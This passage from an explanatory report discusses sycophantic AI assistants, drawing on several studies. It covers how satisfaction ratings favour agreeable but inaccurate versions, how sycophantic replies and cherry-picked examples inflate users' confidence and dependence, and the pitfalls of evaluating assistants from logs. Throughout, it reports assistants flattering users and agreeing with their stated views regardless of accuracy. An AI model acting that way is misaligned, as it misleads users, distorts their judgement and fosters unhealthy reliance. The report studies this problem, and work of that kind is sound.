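Participants rated the first version significantly lower for respect and satisfaction than each of the others. It averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the version with no extra instructions. Ratings of the other three did not differ significantly, although their accuracy ranged from 59.6% to 8.7%. A company that chose a version by satisfaction ratings would have rejected the most reliable one and had no clear reason to avoid the least reliable.

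This doesn't mean people prefer false answers. Participants rated policy discussions that had no agreed right answer, and they never saw the factual test. The instructions changed the assistant's warmth as well as its willingness to agree, so participants may have disliked only the tone. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with advice from one of the four versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

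The version also made no significant difference to how often participants changed their opinions, which happened in about 37% of discussions. Other experiments found effects on judgement when people had more at stake. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered studies with 1,604 people. In one, participants read about a dispute and then saw either a reply that supported their side or one that matched most people's judgement. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model. According to Naveed and Fain's summary, sycophantic replies made people more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

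An assistant can also have this effect without flattery, through the examples it chooses. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models an assistant that picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis, and a user who takes them for a fair sample. Suppose someone suspects that a hidden rule allows only even numbers, when it allows any whole number. In a fair sample, an even number is twice as likely if the rule is even-only, so five in a row would multiply the odds in favour of that rule by 32. If the assistant chose even numbers to suit the guess, they are no evidence at all. In the paper's experiment, people who used GPT with its default behaviour became about a quarter of a standard deviation more confident over three rounds.

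### Which corrections carry over

Correcting for who gives feedback carries over from recommenders to assistants, as the copying example showed, but correcting for what the system offered is much harder. To estimate a new model's performance from an old model's log, an analyst has to weight each logged reply by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. If the new model makes each token of a 100-token reply 10% more likely, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, so a few conversations can dominate the estimate. Public logs also often lack the old model's probabilities. Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't have them for WildChat, so they accepted a biased training objective.

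Random assignment still shows what the assistant caused, but the choice of comparison matters even more than it does for a feed. A recommender can show random videos to get a rough estimate of natural preferences, but random text from an assistant would be useless. The ordinary assistant isn't a neutral comparison either. Without extra instructions, the model that Naveed and Fain tested gave answers matching users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

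Counting later visits as a sign of value looks especially doubtful here. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. After three weeks, users of sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Given a choice of styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. A method that treats lasting return visits as utility would count this growing reliance in the assistant's favour, and a measure of long-term satisfaction with the assistant might do the same.

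Telling users how the system works offers limited protection against persuasion. In the music experiment, a sentence or two about the algorithm changed how people behaved. But a warning had less effect in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), where 2,610 people discussed real personal conflicts with an AI system. A label saying that the system might agree with them even when they were wrong reduced their trust in it, but did not reliably reduce its effect on how right they felt or on their willingness to make peace.

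The assistant's main advantage is that it can ask users what they want. A question such as "Do you want this shorter?" could resolve an ambiguity that would take CIPHER several rounds of edits, and another question could bring up the charts that a user had given up requesting. But the assistant's wording and what it says beforehand can influence the answer. It is therefore safer to ask before giving an opinion, just as a film site can ask for a rating before displaying its prediction.

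For example, someone who wants help with an angry email could say at the start whether they hope to stay on good terms with the recipient. If they are asked again after the conversation and answer differently, the log will contain both answers. Comparing users randomly assigned to different assistants would show how often the assistant causes such a change. The comparison would not show whether users changed their answer because they heard a good argument or merely because they enjoyed being told they were right.
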